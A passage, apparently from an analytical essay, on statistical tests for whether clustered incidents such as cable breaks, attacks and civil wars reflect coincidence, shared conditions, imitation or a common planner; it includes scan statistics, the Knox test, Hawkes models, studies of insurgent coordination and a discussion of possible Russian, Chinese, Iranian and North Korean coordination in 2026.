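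If the analysts had named that week in advance, the Poisson formula would give a probability of 0.6311 for no incidents, 0.2905 for one, 0.0669 for two and 0.0103 for three. These add up to 0.9987, so the probability of four or more would be 0.0013, or about one in 770.

But nobody chose the week in advance, and the analysts would have been just as struck by four incidents in one week of March or August. The chance that at least one of the year's 52 calendar weeks contains four or more incidents is 1 − 0.9987^52, or 6.5%.

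Even this is too low, because a cluster can run from a Thursday to the following Wednesday and split across two calendar weeks. The analysts would have noticed any seven-day stretch, whenever it started. Statisticians call the largest number of incidents in any position of a sliding window the *scan statistic*. Its exact distribution is laborious to calculate, but Terranova, in *Peak finding through Scan Statistics*, gives a simple approximation by Alm:

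P(no window reaches k) ≈ F(k − 1) × exp[−(1 − λw/k) × λ(T − w) × p(k − 1)]

In this formula λ is the rate, T the length of the record and w the length of the window, so λw is the average number of incidents in a window. The Poisson probability of exactly k − 1 incidents in a window is p(k − 1), and F(k − 1) is the probability of k − 1 or fewer. Orford, in *The Analysis of Cosmic Ray Data*, explains the idea behind it, which is to count how often the number in the window rises as the window slides. For four incidents in a year it works like this:

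1. As the window slides through the year, 24 − 0.46 = 23.54 incidents on average enter at its front edge.
2. An incident brings the count to four if the window already holds exactly three, which has probability 0.01026. That makes 23.54 × 0.01026 = 0.241 rises to four in an average year.
3. Some of these rises belong to the same cluster, because one incident can drop out at the back just before another enters at the front. Multiplying by 1 − 0.46/4 = 0.885 allows for the repeats and leaves 0.214.
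4. The chance of no such rise is e^(−0.214) = 0.808. Multiplying by 0.9987, the chance that the first window does not already hold four, gives 0.807.
5. The chance that some seven-day window in the year holds at least four incidents is therefore 1 − 0.807, or about 19%.

Orford compared the approximation with 10,000 simulations and found close agreement. Over five years, the 23.54 in step 1 becomes 119.54 and the 0.214 becomes 1.085, which gives a probability of about 66%. So a cluster with a one-in-770 chance of occurring in a week chosen in advance is more likely than not to turn up in five years of ordinary records. The four incidents then have a 57% chance of being in four different regions, which may look more like a worldwide campaign than four in one region would.

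In July 2014, three passenger planes crashed within eight days, in Ukraine, in Taiwan and on an Air Algérie route. In Understanding Uncertainty's *Another tragic cluster* (2014), the statistician David Spiegelhalter used the previous ten years' total of 91 crashes of commercial planes with 18 or more passengers to estimate how likely such a cluster was. The chance of three crashes in a particular eight-day window was about one in 1,000. The chance that at least one of the 456 separate eight-day windows in ten years contained three was 41%, and he put it at 59% if the window could start at any time. The 59% looks too low. A reader who scattered 91 crashes at random over ten years, 10,000 times, got 76%, and Alm's approximation gives 75%.

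StatsChat's *Air flight crash risk* (2014) notes that the three crashes had separate causes, two of them accidents of different types and one a deliberate shooting. So a cluster's timing can be a coincidence even when someone caused one of the incidents on purpose.

### Choosing the pattern after seeing it

In the 12-region example, the analysts at least had a fixed list of regions, a fixed type of incident and a seven-day window. In practice, people often notice a cluster first and then choose the regions, incident type and time window that fit it best.

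For example, after the four incidents, an analyst might drop as irrelevant to the case the eight regions where nothing happened. The remaining four regions together average eight incidents a year instead of 24, so the chance of at least four in a given week falls from one in 770 to one in 49,000. This makes the same cluster look about 60 times rarer.

Analysts have similar freedom in choosing the length of the window. In a year of the invented record, the chance of three incidents within two days is about 16%, of four within seven days 19%, and of five within a fortnight 20%. An analyst who would have raised the alarm over any of these has a more than 20% chance of a false alarm, possibly much more, because the patterns only partly overlap. Watching several types of incident can raise the chance even further. With ten unrelated types, each with 24 incidents a year, the chance that at least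 one type produces four in seven days is 88%.

Physicists who study cosmic rays had the same trouble when looking for bursts of particles. Orford notes that they were often free to choose when each time interval started and how long it lasted. He thought they had reported more bursts than their data could justify.

The birthday problem shows how easily dates can coincide by chance. According to Cut the Knot, a mathematics website, 23 people are enough for an even chance that two of them share a birthday, but 253 are needed for an even chance that one of them was born on a particular date, such as 4 July. Two attacks on the same day are like the shared birthday, because an analyst would have noticed a match on any date. If 24 incidents are scattered at random over a year, there is a 54% chance that at least two share a date.

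Diaconis and Mosteller described what they called the law of truly large numbers. According to MathWorld, the law holds that when there are a great many events, extremely unlikely coincidences are possible and perhaps even common. Something with a one-in-a-million chance on any given occasion should happen about ten times in ten million occasions. World affairs offer an enormous number of occasions, since a match can involve any pair of countries, any anniversary or any kind of accident.

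The cleanest remedy is to choose the window, the regions and the incident types before looking at the data. If someone has already looked, analysts can treat the cluster as a hypothesis and test it on later incidents, though in a crisis they may not have time to wait. They can also demand stronger evidence by using the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. An analyst who tests ten incident types then needs a p-value below 0.005 for any one of them. The correction is valid however much the tests overlap, but it is too strict when they overlap heavily, as tests of neighbouring windows do.

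A more precise correction is to repeat the entire search on simulated data. A computer scatters the incidents at random, searches every window, region and type the analyst considered, and records the most striking cluster. After thousands of repetitions, the analyst can compare the real cluster with the ones recorded. StatsChat did a simple version for the plane crashes, with 10,000 random arrangements. None of these corrections helps if an analyst tried forty windows and reported only one, because readers do not know how many tests to correct for.

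### Kulldorff's scan statistic

The sliding window in the 12-region example ignored where the incidents happened. Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005), in *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, developed a scan that covers both place and time for New York City's health department, which monitored daily visits to hospital emergency departments. A computer draws circles of every radius up to 5 km around points on the map and pairs each circle with periods covering the last one to seven days. Each pair is a candidate cluster, and there can be millions.

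The null model is that the areas always share each day's cases in the same proportions. The expected number of cases in an area on a given day is therefore the area's total multiplied by the day's total, divided by the total for all areas and days. The computer scores each candidate as

(c/μ)^c × ((C − c)/(C − μ))^(C − c)

where c is the number of cases inside the candidate, μ is the expected number and C is the total. In the invented year of 24 incidents, suppose two neighbouring regions had six of them and a certain week had four. The expected number for those regions in that week is 6 × 4/24 = 1. If all four of the week's incidents fell there, the score would be 4^4 × (20/23)^20, or about 16.

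To find out whether 16 is a high score, the computer shuffles the dates among the locations 999 times, repeating the whole search and keeping the best score each time. If the real best score ranks among the top 50 of the 1,000 scores, the p-value is at most 0.05. The p-value accounts for the many candidates because the computer ran the same search on the shuffled data as on the real data.

Kulldorff and colleagues tried the method on a year of past records of diarrhoea visits. The strongest signal in the analysis by patients' home address came on 9 February 2002, when 17 postcode areas in the southern Bronx and northern Manhattan had 63 cases in two days, when 34.7 were expected. Chance would produce a signal that strong about once in five and a half years. A sharp citywide rise followed immediately.

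The method is weak for international crises because its null model takes each day's total as given. Suppose each of the 12 regions has the same number of incidents over the year, and in one week every region has exactly one. The expected number in each region that week is then also one, so the method would not detect a planner who struck everywhere at once. Neill (2009), in *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection*, added artificial outbreaks to real health data and found that Kulldorff's original spatial statistic similarly performed very poorly at detecting outbreaks that affected a large part of the monitored area.

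Analysts who suspect a worldwide campaign should therefore also run a scan over time alone, as in the 12-region example. Kulldorff and colleagues note that purely temporal methods suit outbreaks that affect all areas at the same time but may detect one that starts locally too late.

### The Knox test

The Knox test counts the pairs of incidents that occurred within a chosen distance and a chosen time of each other, such as 50 km and 30 days. Under the null model, where incidents happen is unrelated to when they happen, although some places and some months may have more incidents than others.

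In an invented example, 24 incidents make 24 × 23/2 = 276 pairs. If 40 of the pairs are close in space and 30 are close in time, the expected number close in both is 40 × 30/276, or about 4.3. If analysts find eleven, they repeatedly shuffle the dates among the incidents, keeping the places fixed, and count how often a shuffled list has eleven or more.

Epidemiologists use the test to look for contagion. *Spatiotemporal analysis and the characteristics of the case transmission network*, a study of Covid-19 in Zhejiang, China, also used a version that counts pairs of cases a set number of days apart to estimate how long one case takes to lead to the next. The same calculation could show whether attacks tend to follow one another at a typical interval, but only among incidents near each other.

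The results depend on the limits chosen for distance and time. *Spatial and space–time clustering of childhood acute leukaemia in France* tested 35 combinations of seven distances and five lengths of time. Even without any real clustering, one or two of 35 such tests should give a p-value below 0.05. Bychkov, Engsner and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Space–time clustering of childhood high hyperdiploid B-cell precursor acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, a study of 1,629 Swedish children and adolescents, by fixing 54 combinations in advance and calculating one p-value for the whole grid. For the subtype named in the title, the smallest p-value for place and date of birth was 0.001 for a single combination, but 0.005 for the grid. For place and date of diagnosis, the p-value for the grid was 0.011.

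Bychkov and colleagues found no significant clustering in the other three patient groups they tested. Their correction covered the 54 combinations but not the eight tests they ran by testing four groups at both birth and diagnosis. A Bonferroni correction for eight tests would require a p-value below 0.00625, so the result for birth would remain significant but the result for diagnosis would not.

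The study also corrected for changes in population. If one town grows quickly while another shrinks, the growing town's cases will bunch in the later years even without contagion. Likewise, a region that has just laid several new sea cables will have more breaks close together in place and time. Another problem, described in *Space–time clustering patterns in childhood leukaemia support a role for infection*, is that incidents near the edge of the area or period have fewer possible neighbours.

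The ordinary Knox test is of little use for crises in different parts of the world. In the invented week of the cable, the border clash and the power failure, no two incidents were close in space, so the count is zero whether or not they were coordinated. Analysts could replace distance with another kind of closeness, such as the same type of target or method of attack, and shuffle the dates as before. They would have to define "the same method" before they saw which incidents were close in time.

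### Event coincidence analysis

To measure whether events of one kind tend to follow events of another, Donges, Schleussner and colleagues (2016) compare two lists of dates, A and B, in *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series*. The *precursor rate* is the share of A events that had at least one B event in a set period beforehand, and the *trigger rate* is the share of B events that had at least one A event in the period afterwards. The two can differ widely. If every border clash (A) follows a cable break (B) within the set period, but most cable breaks are not followed by a clash, the precursor rate is 100% and the trigger rate is low.

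The simplest null model treats the two lists as independent Poisson processes. The chance that a given A event has a B event in the preceding period is 1 − (1 − ΔT/T)^N, where ΔT is the length of that period, T the length of the record and N the number of B events. In an invented example, a ten-year record contains 40 cable breaks and 30 border clashes, and the period is seven days. Under the null model, each clash has a 7.4% chance of following a cable break within a week, so about 2.2 of the 30 would do so on average. If six did, the p-value would be about 0.02.

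This formula requires events that are rare and scattered evenly over the record. Siegmund, Siegmund and Donner (2016), in *CoinCalc*, warn that a significant result can mean either that the lists are connected or that the formula does not suit the data. Their software offers two alternative tests. One repeatedly assigns the events random dates. The other builds artificial lists that keep the original pattern of gaps between events, which allows for events that naturally come in bursts. Donges and colleagues used the random-date test to study floods and epidemics in individual countries since the 1950s, and found evidence that floods triggered epidemics.

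Scharwächter and Müller (2020), in *Does Terrorism Trigger Online Hate Speech?*, adapted the method to test whether Islamist attacks led to bursts of hateful posts on Twitter. They used the 17 attacks in Western Europe and North America from 2015 to 2017 that wounded at least ten people. For each of the 1,096 days in that period, they counted posts containing one of three terms: the anti-Muslim hashtag #stopislam, the Muslim counter-slogan #notinmyname, and the Arabic word *kafir* (unbeliever), which jihadists use as a term of hate. They subtracted the average of the previous 30 days so that a slow change in a term's popularity would not be counted as a burst.

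Scharwächter and Müller tested whether the use of three terms rose after attacks. They counted a coincidence when a term's use rose above a threshold within seven days after an attack. The choice of threshold could decide the result, so they used 32 thresholds and developed a single test for the whole set. The link was significant for #stopislam (p = 0.0317) but not for *kafir* (p = 0.2075) or #notinmyname (p = 0.3561). After 60% of the attacks, use of #stopislam rose above the level it exceeded on only 5% of days. The other two terms would also have been significant at some individual thresholds, so a researcher free to pick the threshold could have reported a link for all three.

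The result for #stopislam is only suggestive. It held for periods of four to eight days, but the main test did not detect it at nine to fourteen days, and no test did at sixteen. Scharwächter and Müller explain that an unnecessarily long period makes the tests less sensitive. Overlap may also contribute, because the method assumes well-separated events and the attacks in Nice and Ansbach in July 2016 were only ten days apart. The main test corrected for the 32 thresholds but not for the three terms. A Bonferroni correction for three terms would require p < 0.0167.

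Many of the posts containing #stopislam condemned the hashtag, so a burst in its use shows that hateful posts had drawn attention but doesn't measure how many there were. Scharwächter and Müller also say that a full causal analysis would have to rule out other factors that influence both attacks and posts. Such a factor is hard to imagine for terrorism and Twitter, but a fuel shortage could cause both cable breaks and border clashes.

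Event coincidence analysis also needs repeated events. It can show that clashes tended to follow cable breaks over ten years, but it cannot test whether the incidents of a single extraordinary week coincided by chance. It would also miss a planner who varies the delay, waiting three days after one incident and three months after another.

### What a significant result establishes

The Baltic cable breaks show how much a result depends on the null model. Three of the nine events in the table of Baltic breaks came within four days, from 30 December 2025 to 2 January 2026. If breaks had occurred at a steady rate from January 2023 to January 2026, the probability of three within any four days would be about 0.4% by Alm's approximation. But all nine events fell between October and February. If breaks happen only in those months, the probability rises to about 2%, or to 6% for a window of seven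 days instead of four.

None of these figures is correct, because the dates suggested both the four-day window and the restriction to winter. The rate also comes from the same nine events, including the three in question. For a rate that varies in a known way, Terranova describes adjusting the width of the window so that it always contains the same expected number of events. But he adds that estimating such a rate from data that may contain a cluster remained, in general, an unsolved problem. Repair logs from earlier winters would help more than refining the formula.

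A non-significant result is only weak evidence against a plan, especially when incidents are rare. In the 12-region example, a year's record would need five incidents within seven days to be significant at the 5% level (the probability of such a cluster by chance is 2.5%). If a planner spread three incidents over a week, the total would reach five only when at least two unrelated incidents happened in that week. This happens in about 8% of weeks, so the test would miss the plan more than nine times in ten.

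A significant result shows that the data depart from the null model. The p-value is not the probability that the incidents were a coincidence, because the calculation assumes that they were. It also does not identify which assumption failed. The same p-value could arise because the rate changed, one incident prompted another, reporters looked harder, or somebody planned the whole series. When Kulldorff and colleagues first ran their scan in New York, it produced several highly significant outbreak signals that turned out to be caused by missing or incomplete hospital data.

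## Separating a common planner from shared conditions, imitation and opportunism

The tests so far mostly compare a record of incidents with what we would expect if incidents occurred at a steady rate. Real rates change, and a changing rate produces clusters even if no incident influences another and nobody plans anything.

In the invented record of 12 regions and 24 incidents a year, the chance of at least four incidents in a week chosen in advance was 0.13%. If a quarter of the weeks have three times the rate of the rest and the yearly total stays at 24, an ordinary week averages 0.31 incidents and a bad week 0.92. The Poisson formula gives a 0.03% chance of four or more in an ordinary week and 1.45% in a bad one. For a week chosen in advance, the chance is now 0.25 × 1.45% + 0.75 × 0.03%, or about 0.38%, three times what it was.

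If the bad weeks form a single 13-week season, the chance that some seven-day stretch of the year contains four incidents rises from 19% to about 40%. When a week contains four incidents, it is a bad week 94% of the time. Analysts who find such a cluster should therefore check what was unusual about the season before looking for a common planner.

Analysts can rarely tell from the counts alone that the rate has changed. Under a steady Poisson process, the variance of the weekly counts equals their mean, while in this example, where the rate changes, it would be 1.15 times the mean. But in one year of 52 weeks, chance typically moves that ratio by about 0.2 either way, so analysts would need six or seven years of records to detect the difference. They do better to measure the suspected condition directly, such as storms, fuel prices or elections, and to compare bad weeks only with other bad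 weeks.

### Stresses that synchronise crises

Crisis rates can rise in many countries at once because the countries depend on the same things. *Synchronous Failure*, by Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, describes how this can grow into a global crisis. First, several stresses combine within one system, such as a country's food supply, until its behaviour changes abruptly. If several largely separate systems change at about the same time, the resulting problems interact and cause a much larger crisis, which then spreads across borders.

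Their cases are the financial, energy and food crises of 2008 and 2009. Farms need fuel and fertiliser, so higher energy prices raise food prices. In April 2008, protests over food prices broke out in Haiti and Egypt. An analyst who listed only the protests would have found a cluster across two continents that no common planner had organised.

Two well-chosen cases illustrate the framework but cannot test it. A test would also have to include years when similar stresses built up and no global crisis followed. For an analyst, the useful part is the second stage, in which crises that began independently start to make one another worse. Shared conditions explain why the crises began at the same time, but not everything that happens once they interact.

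### Self-exciting models

In 1971 the statistician Alan Hawkes described a process in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. Seismologists use models of this kind for aftershocks. In a common version, the rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ nβe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the background rate and the sum runs over all past incidents, which happened at times tᵢ. Each incident directly triggers n further incidents on average, and β sets how fast the resulting increase in the rate fades. If n is below 1, every chain of triggered incidents eventually dies out and the long-run average rate is μ/(1 − n).

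Suppose, with invented numbers, that the background is 12 incidents a year, that n is 0.5, and that a triggered incident follows its trigger by seven days on average. The yearly average is then 12/(1 − 0.5) = 24, the same as in the 12-region record. But immediately after an isolated incident, the rate jumps from 12 to 38 a year, and half of that increase is gone after five days.

Analysts fit the model by finding the values of μ, n and β that make the observed dates most probable. An n well above zero suggests that incidents lead to more incidents, but it does not show how. Saboteurs copying a news story, a militia taking revenge, and a planner sending out teams a few days apart could all produce the same n.

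A worse problem is that n can be well above zero when no incident triggers any other. In the example with bad weeks, each week has a 25% chance of being bad, and bad weeks contain half of all incidents. Once one incident has happened, the chance that the week is bad rises to 50%, so the expected rate for the rest of that week rises by a third, from 0.46 to 0.61 incidents a week. The first incident is only evidence of conditions that were already there, but a Hawkes model with a constant background would attribute the increase to that incident.

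Letting the background rate vary helps if it can change as fast as real conditions do. But a rate that flexible can also fit increases caused by imitation, so an analyst may attribute a wave of copycat attacks to shared conditions.

### Why shared conditions can pass for imitation

The difficulty goes beyond Hawkes models. Shalizi and Thomas's *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2010) examines it in social networks. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties, and contagion here means that one person's behaviour influences another's.

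"Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies" gives the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian. They may have become friends because both like jumping off bridges, or because both like roller coasters, a taste that comes from the same love of thrills. Or they may both have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge when it collapsed in November 1940. Restraining Joey helps keep Ian from jumping only if Joey's example inspired him. The same applies to governments that hope to prevent a second crisis by stopping the first.

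The argument also applies to states. Suppose two governments are allies partly because both are short of money, and being short of money also makes border incidents more likely. An analyst can see the alliance and the incidents but not the shortage of money.

1. An incident on the first government's border last month is evidence that the first government is short of money.
2. Allies resemble each other in this respect, so it is also evidence that the second is short of money.
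3. A shortage makes an incident on the second government's border more likely this month.

The first government's incidents therefore help to predict the second's, even though neither influenced the other. They still do so after accounting for the second government's own past incidents, because those reflect the shortage only imperfectly. Shalizi and Thomas show that no amount of such data can separate the two explanations without strong further assumptions, and that assuming linear relationships is not enough.

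Some researchers had hoped that the direction of friendship ties would help separate influence from shared background. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mostly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared background should affect both alike. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody and still found stronger predictions in one direction. An analyst who finds that crises in one region usually precede those in another should be equally cautious, because the first region may respond sooner to the same stress.

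The opposite mistake is also possible. In another of their simulations, a trait with no effect on people's choices came to predict those choices, because behaviour spread among people who shared the trait. Analysts could likewise blame poverty for attacks that spread by imitation among countries that happen to be poor.

There are two main ways to separate imitation from the effect of a shared hidden trait. One is to measure the trait, or at least the part of it that affects either the behaviour or the tie between the actors. The other is to find a similar case where influence was impossible, such as a third government equally short of money whose border commanders could not have heard about the first incident. If incidents rise there too, imitation is not needed to explain the rise.

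Measuring how similar the actors are is still not enough, because they may also share surroundings. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding. For example, two neighbouring states with nothing in common politically can suffer the same drought.

### Contagion between civil wars

Buhaug and Gleditsch had to separate contagion from shared conditions before they could conclude that civil wars have a neighbourhood effect. Countries tend to have incomes similar to their neighbours' (the correlation is 0.77), and poor countries have more civil wars, so these wars could cluster without spreading across borders. An earlier study by Hegre and colleagues had attributed the clustering entirely to domestic conditions, mainly income and type of government. Buhaug and Gleditsch objected that the study counted only major wars, so it could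 have missed contagion to or from smaller ones.

They used conflicts from 1950 to 2001 that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year, and estimated the chance that a new conflict would begin in each country in each year. They first included only conditions in the surrounding region, then added the country's own income, level of democracy and population. If similar conditions explained the clustering, the effect of a war in a neighboring country should have disappeared once these were added.

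The effect shrank by about 30% but remained statistically significant. In the first version, a country with a war next door was nearly twice as likely to see a new conflict as one without. After the second step, its odds were still almost 50% higher. The effect also held when each country was compared only with itself in other years, which removes the influence of conditions that never change, and when countries with a war next door were matched with similar countries without one.

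The detailed results are better evidence about the mechanism than the overall effect is. Among countries with a war next door, none of the length of the shared border, the distance to the fighting or the number of deaths made a significant difference. A second neighbouring war added little to the risk from the first. Ethnic ties to a group in the neighbouring war did matter, but that result was only just significant. The clearest finding was that separatist wars next door made new separatist wars much more likely, but had no significant effect on wars for control of the government.

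That pattern is hard to explain by general poverty or weak government, which should encourage both kinds of war. It fits both imitation by groups with similar grievances and help from kin across the border. But some shared conditions are specific to separatism. When a multinational state collapses, as the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia did, several regions may try to break away because the central authority they shared has gone. Neither the within-country comparison nor the matching controls for unmeasured conditions that change from year to year. Buhaug and Gleditsch accept that they may have omitted a condition that matters, although they found no sign that the candidates they tested did.

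A neighbourhood effect can also result from government decisions. Black's (2012) doctoral thesis, *The Spread of Violent Civil Conflict*, calls such spread "Rare, State-Driven, and Preventable". If governments carry wars across borders by arming rebels, the statistics will look like contagion even though someone chose to intervene each time.

### Inferring hidden alliances from simultaneous attacks

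Trebbi and Weese (2015), in *Insurgency and Small Wars*, tried to detect common planners directly by using only the dates and places of attacks to infer how many separate insurgent organisations were active in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Experts disagreed about whether the Afghan Taliban were one organisation or a loose coalition. *Econometrica* published a revised version of the paper in 2019.

The method relies on the fact that organised insurgent groups often attack several places on the same day to show recruits and donors that they can coordinate without being caught. If two districts repeatedly suffer attacks on the same days, one organisation may be active in both.

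The model contains two kinds of attacker. Unorganised militants attack independently, with a probability that does not change from day to day. Members of an organised group share a daily probability of attacking, which is high on some days and low on others, and different groups' good and bad days are unrelated. Under these assumptions, the covariance of daily attacks in districts i and k, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is

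σ² × (aᵢ₁aₖ₁ + aᵢ₂aₖ₂ + …)

where aᵢ₁ is the number of members group 1 has in district i, and σ² measures how much a group's daily probability varies. A pair of districts with no group in common has a covariance of zero.

If each district has at most one attack a day, the covariance equals the excess that Reichenbach's principle starts from, P(A and B) − P(A)P(B). Suppose, with invented numbers, that two districts are each attacked on 10% of days. If the attacks were independent, both districts would be attacked on 1% of days, or 20 days in 2,000. If both are attacked on 60 days, or 3%, the covariance is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02.

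The Afghan data came from a US government database covering 398 districts over 2,082 days, ending in 2009. For Pakistan, Trebbi and Weese used a fuller academic database for May 2008 to October 2011. Their procedure ran roughly as follows:

1. Calculate the covariance for every pair of districts, using only variation within each month, so that seasons and long-term trends do not count.
2. Estimate how much of each district's own variation comes from unorganised militants, and remove it.
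3. Sort the districts into groups whose attacks tend to fall on the same days. If districts A and B move together, and so do C and D, but there is no link between the pairs, the data suggest two organisations.
4. Repeat the sorting on shuffled data in which no groups exist, and accept an additional group only if it improves the fit by more than it does in the shuffled data.

They found one organised group in Afghanistan and four in Pakistan. The four largely matched ethnic homelands: 87% of Sindhi districts fell into one group and 62% of Baloch districts into another. The match was weaker for Pashtun districts (58%) and Punjabi ones (49%). The method used no information on ethnicity, so the match is good evidence that the groups are real.

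The method's findings are less certain. Trebbi and Weese's *Supplement to "Insurgency and Small Wars"* (2019) compares the groups it detected with a separate terrorism database that names attackers. For simultaneous attacks in Balochistan, the database attributed 32% to the Baloch Republican Army and listed no attacker for the rest. The group in the data may therefore be one organisation, or several that respond to the same anniversaries and grievances. The best result came from Sindh, where the method detected coordinated attacks from early 2011. The database first recorded the Sindhudesh Liberation Army as coordinating attacks in February 2012, when 12 bombs were planted on railway tracks on one day. But this was a test on past data, and the group had already left pamphlets at a bombing in November 2010.

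The published Afghan tests mostly reject the idea that there was no organisation at all, and they fail to find a second group. This is weaker than the claim by Trebbi (2019), in *Quantitative Approaches to Violence, Small Wars, and Insurgencies*, that the methods formally reject a fragmented Taliban. In the supplement's version of the test, dividing the Afghan districts in two explained hardly more than dividing shuffled data did (p = 0.40). A united Taliban would be expected to produce this result, but so would a divided one whose divisions were too faint to detect. In simulations with noisy data and four real groups, one of the methods used in the working paper most often found only one.

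A condition shared by the whole country for a day, such as a religious holiday or an inflammatory news story, might also make unorganised militants everywhere more likely to attack. Trebbi and Weese acknowledge in their supplement that such days would give these militants the same statistical structure as an organised group. To allow for this, they also shuffled the data in a way that kept the total for each day and each district. The evidence for a group held in one version of this test (p = 0.03) and was borderline in another (p = 0.06). But the test assumes that a day's events affect all districts in proportion, so a news story that angered people only in the Pashtun areas could still look like the work of a planner.

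Several other things could mislead the method:

- *The government's timing.* If the army sends patrols into many valleys on one morning, separate gangs may all shoot at them. Trebbi and Weese checked descriptions of 124 sets of simultaneous attacks in Afghanistan. The word "patrol" appeared in only four, while checkpoints and posts, which insurgents could attack on any day, were common.
- *Groups in one place.* A group confined to a single district looks the same as unorganised militants, because it has no second district to match.
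- *Coordination only with neighbours.* If cells cooperate only with nearby cells, the method may split one organisation into several.
- *Fighters who travel.* A group that moves its members around cannot attack everywhere at once, so its districts would show a negative covariance. The observed covariances were mostly positive.
- *Cooperation between groups.* Two independent groups that chose the same days would appear as one. In the terrorism database only 50 of 6,718 sets of multiple attacks named two distinct groups, but a third of the sets named no group at all.

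The method is much harder to apply to international crises because it needs hundreds or thousands of attacks, and the table of Baltic cable breaks has nine events. It also depends on attackers who want others to notice their coordination. According to the supplement, terrorist groups claimed about 24% of attacks that were part of a set and 13% of single attacks. A state engaged in coordinated manipulation wants to hide its coordination, and it can stagger the incidents to remove most of the covariance.

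### Russia, China, Iran and North Korea

The war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026 made opportunism an urgent concern. A column in The Cipher Brief considered whether Russia might attack the Baltic states, or China move against Taiwan, while American forces were busy and using up key weapons. It argued that both could act without a secret joint plan if Moscow and Beijing reached "the same strategic conclusion." The moves could also come in sequence, with China exploiting a European crisis that Russia had started, or the reverse.

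Parallel opportunism would produce a strong correlation between Russian and Chinese actions. In Reichenbach's terms, American distraction is the common cause, because it makes each government more likely to act whether or not it has spoken to the other. Two simultaneous offensives during the Iran war would therefore be weaker evidence of a plan than the same two offensives in a year when the United States was not distracted.

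The start of the war is poor evidence of a plan among the four, since American and Israeli strikes started it and none of the four chose the date. Any case for coordination has to rest on how the others responded and whether they had agreed on that response beforehand.

The column's historical parallel is 1941. Germany declared war on the United States within days of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, although the two allies had done little joint planning and Hitler did not know the attack was coming. Japan chose not to attack the Soviet Union while German troops were close to Moscow. But in late November the German foreign minister, Ribbentrop, had assured Japan's ambassador that Germany would join if Japan went to war with the United States, so the case falls between a joint operation and pure opportunism. A standing promise can make two states act within days of each other even if neither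 knows the other's date, and analysts looking only for a shared timetable would miss that connection.

The Cipher Brief also points to distrust between the Russian and Chinese intelligence services, which try to recruit each other's officers. This distrust makes a detailed joint war plan less likely, because each side would have to reveal secrets to the other. It is a weaker argument against a narrow agreement, such as a warning to be ready in a certain month. The article is an opinion column and offers informed judgement on these points but little documentary evidence.

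In their 2025 threat assessment, American intelligence agencies said that the four states were challenging American interests "individually and collectively", according to International Intrigue's *US sounds the alarm with intelligence warning*. They also warned that growing cooperation raised the risk that hostilities with one could draw in another, according to a press report reposted by the Christian Community Forum. The agencies were more restrained in 2026. ThePrint reports that they called the relationships limited and primarily bilateral, and said that the concept of "adversary alignment" overstates the depth of the states' cooperation.

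Cooperation may have turned out shallower than the agencies feared, but a change of wording between two annual reports does not prove it. The contents of these reports are partly an editorial decision. The 2025 edition, for example, omitted climate change for the first time in more than a decade.

Coordination among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea can be bilateral, so a common planner may exist in one of their six pairs and not in the others. North Korea cannot have sent troops to Russia without an agreement between the two governments, so they count as a common planner for that deployment. The deployment is not evidence either way on whether China timed a naval exercise to suit Iran.

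Support can also increase the number of crises without anyone choosing their dates. The 2026 assessment says that trade and Chinese economic help have enabled Russia and Iran to withstand sanctions. A government that can sustain longer confrontations may start more of them, and more of them will then overlap. The same assessment describes a record number of armed conflicts, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The US Intelligence Community's Report* (2026). A crisis involving one of the four is therefore now more likely to coincide with another war.

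Similar behaviour is even weaker evidence of a common planner. Gabbard (2026), the US director of national intelligence, said in the *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* that Russia, China, North Korea, Iran and Pakistan have all been developing missiles. But governments can want the same weapons for their own reasons; Pakistan's main rival, for example, is India.

Early preparation is weaker evidence of coordination by states than by saboteurs, because armed forces keep plans ready for years. A Chinese blockade plan that predates the Iran war proves very little. Burdensome steps that make sense only for a particular date, such as loading ammunition or cancelling leave, would be stronger evidence if they were taken before an outsider could have known that another crisis was coming.

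The best sign of a joint plan may be a state acting at a bad time for itself, because a partner sometimes has to accept a moment that suits the other, while an opportunist can choose its own. Military planners usually regard April and October as the calmest months for crossing the Taiwan Strait. A Chinese landing in April during a crisis in the Baltic would fit either opportunism or a joint plan. A landing in winter storms, days after a Russian attack, would be much harder to explain without an agreement, although Beijing might still accept rough seas if it believed the American distraction would soon end.

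## Finding evidence that ties incidents to one actor

Timing can make an agreement between two actors more or less plausible, but it cannot show that the same people were behind two incidents. To show that, investigators need traces left by the people themselves.

A useful test of whether evidence ties two incidents to one actor is whether a stranger could have produced it by reading about the first incident and copying it. A stranger could copy anything the press reported, including the target, the method and the slogan, but could not use a password that only the first intruder knew or be paid by whoever paid the first intruder. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by this test, strongest first.

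| Evidence | What would tie two incidents together | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted or captured communications | An order, dated before both incidents, that names both | Forgery, or a subordinate's boast |
| Money | One payer who paid both sets of perpetrators beforehand | A broker who handles payments for unrelated clients |
| Recruited intermediaries | One handler who instructed both sets of perpetrators | A freelance handler with several employers |
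| Shared infrastructure | Both attacks came from a server that one group controlled at the time | Another customer rented the server later, or somebody broke into it |
| Technical traces | An unpublished program or password used in both attacks | Public tools, copied code, planted text |
| Motive | An actor who gains only if both incidents happen | Many actors hold the same grudge |

The table's order is rough because the quality of the evidence varies a lot within each row. An unpublished program found in two attacks is better evidence than an ambiguous remark on a tapped telephone. A claim of responsibility could fall almost anywhere in the table, since its value depends entirely on the unpublished details it contains.

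Evidence can also link incidents without revealing who directed them. If two arsonists in different countries took instructions from the same anonymous account, their fires are linked even if nobody learns who ran the account.

Outsiders mostly see evidence from the lower half of the table. Publishing an intercepted order shows the target which channel is being monitored, so governments tend to publish the servers and tools and keep any intercepts secret.

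### Three levels of attribution

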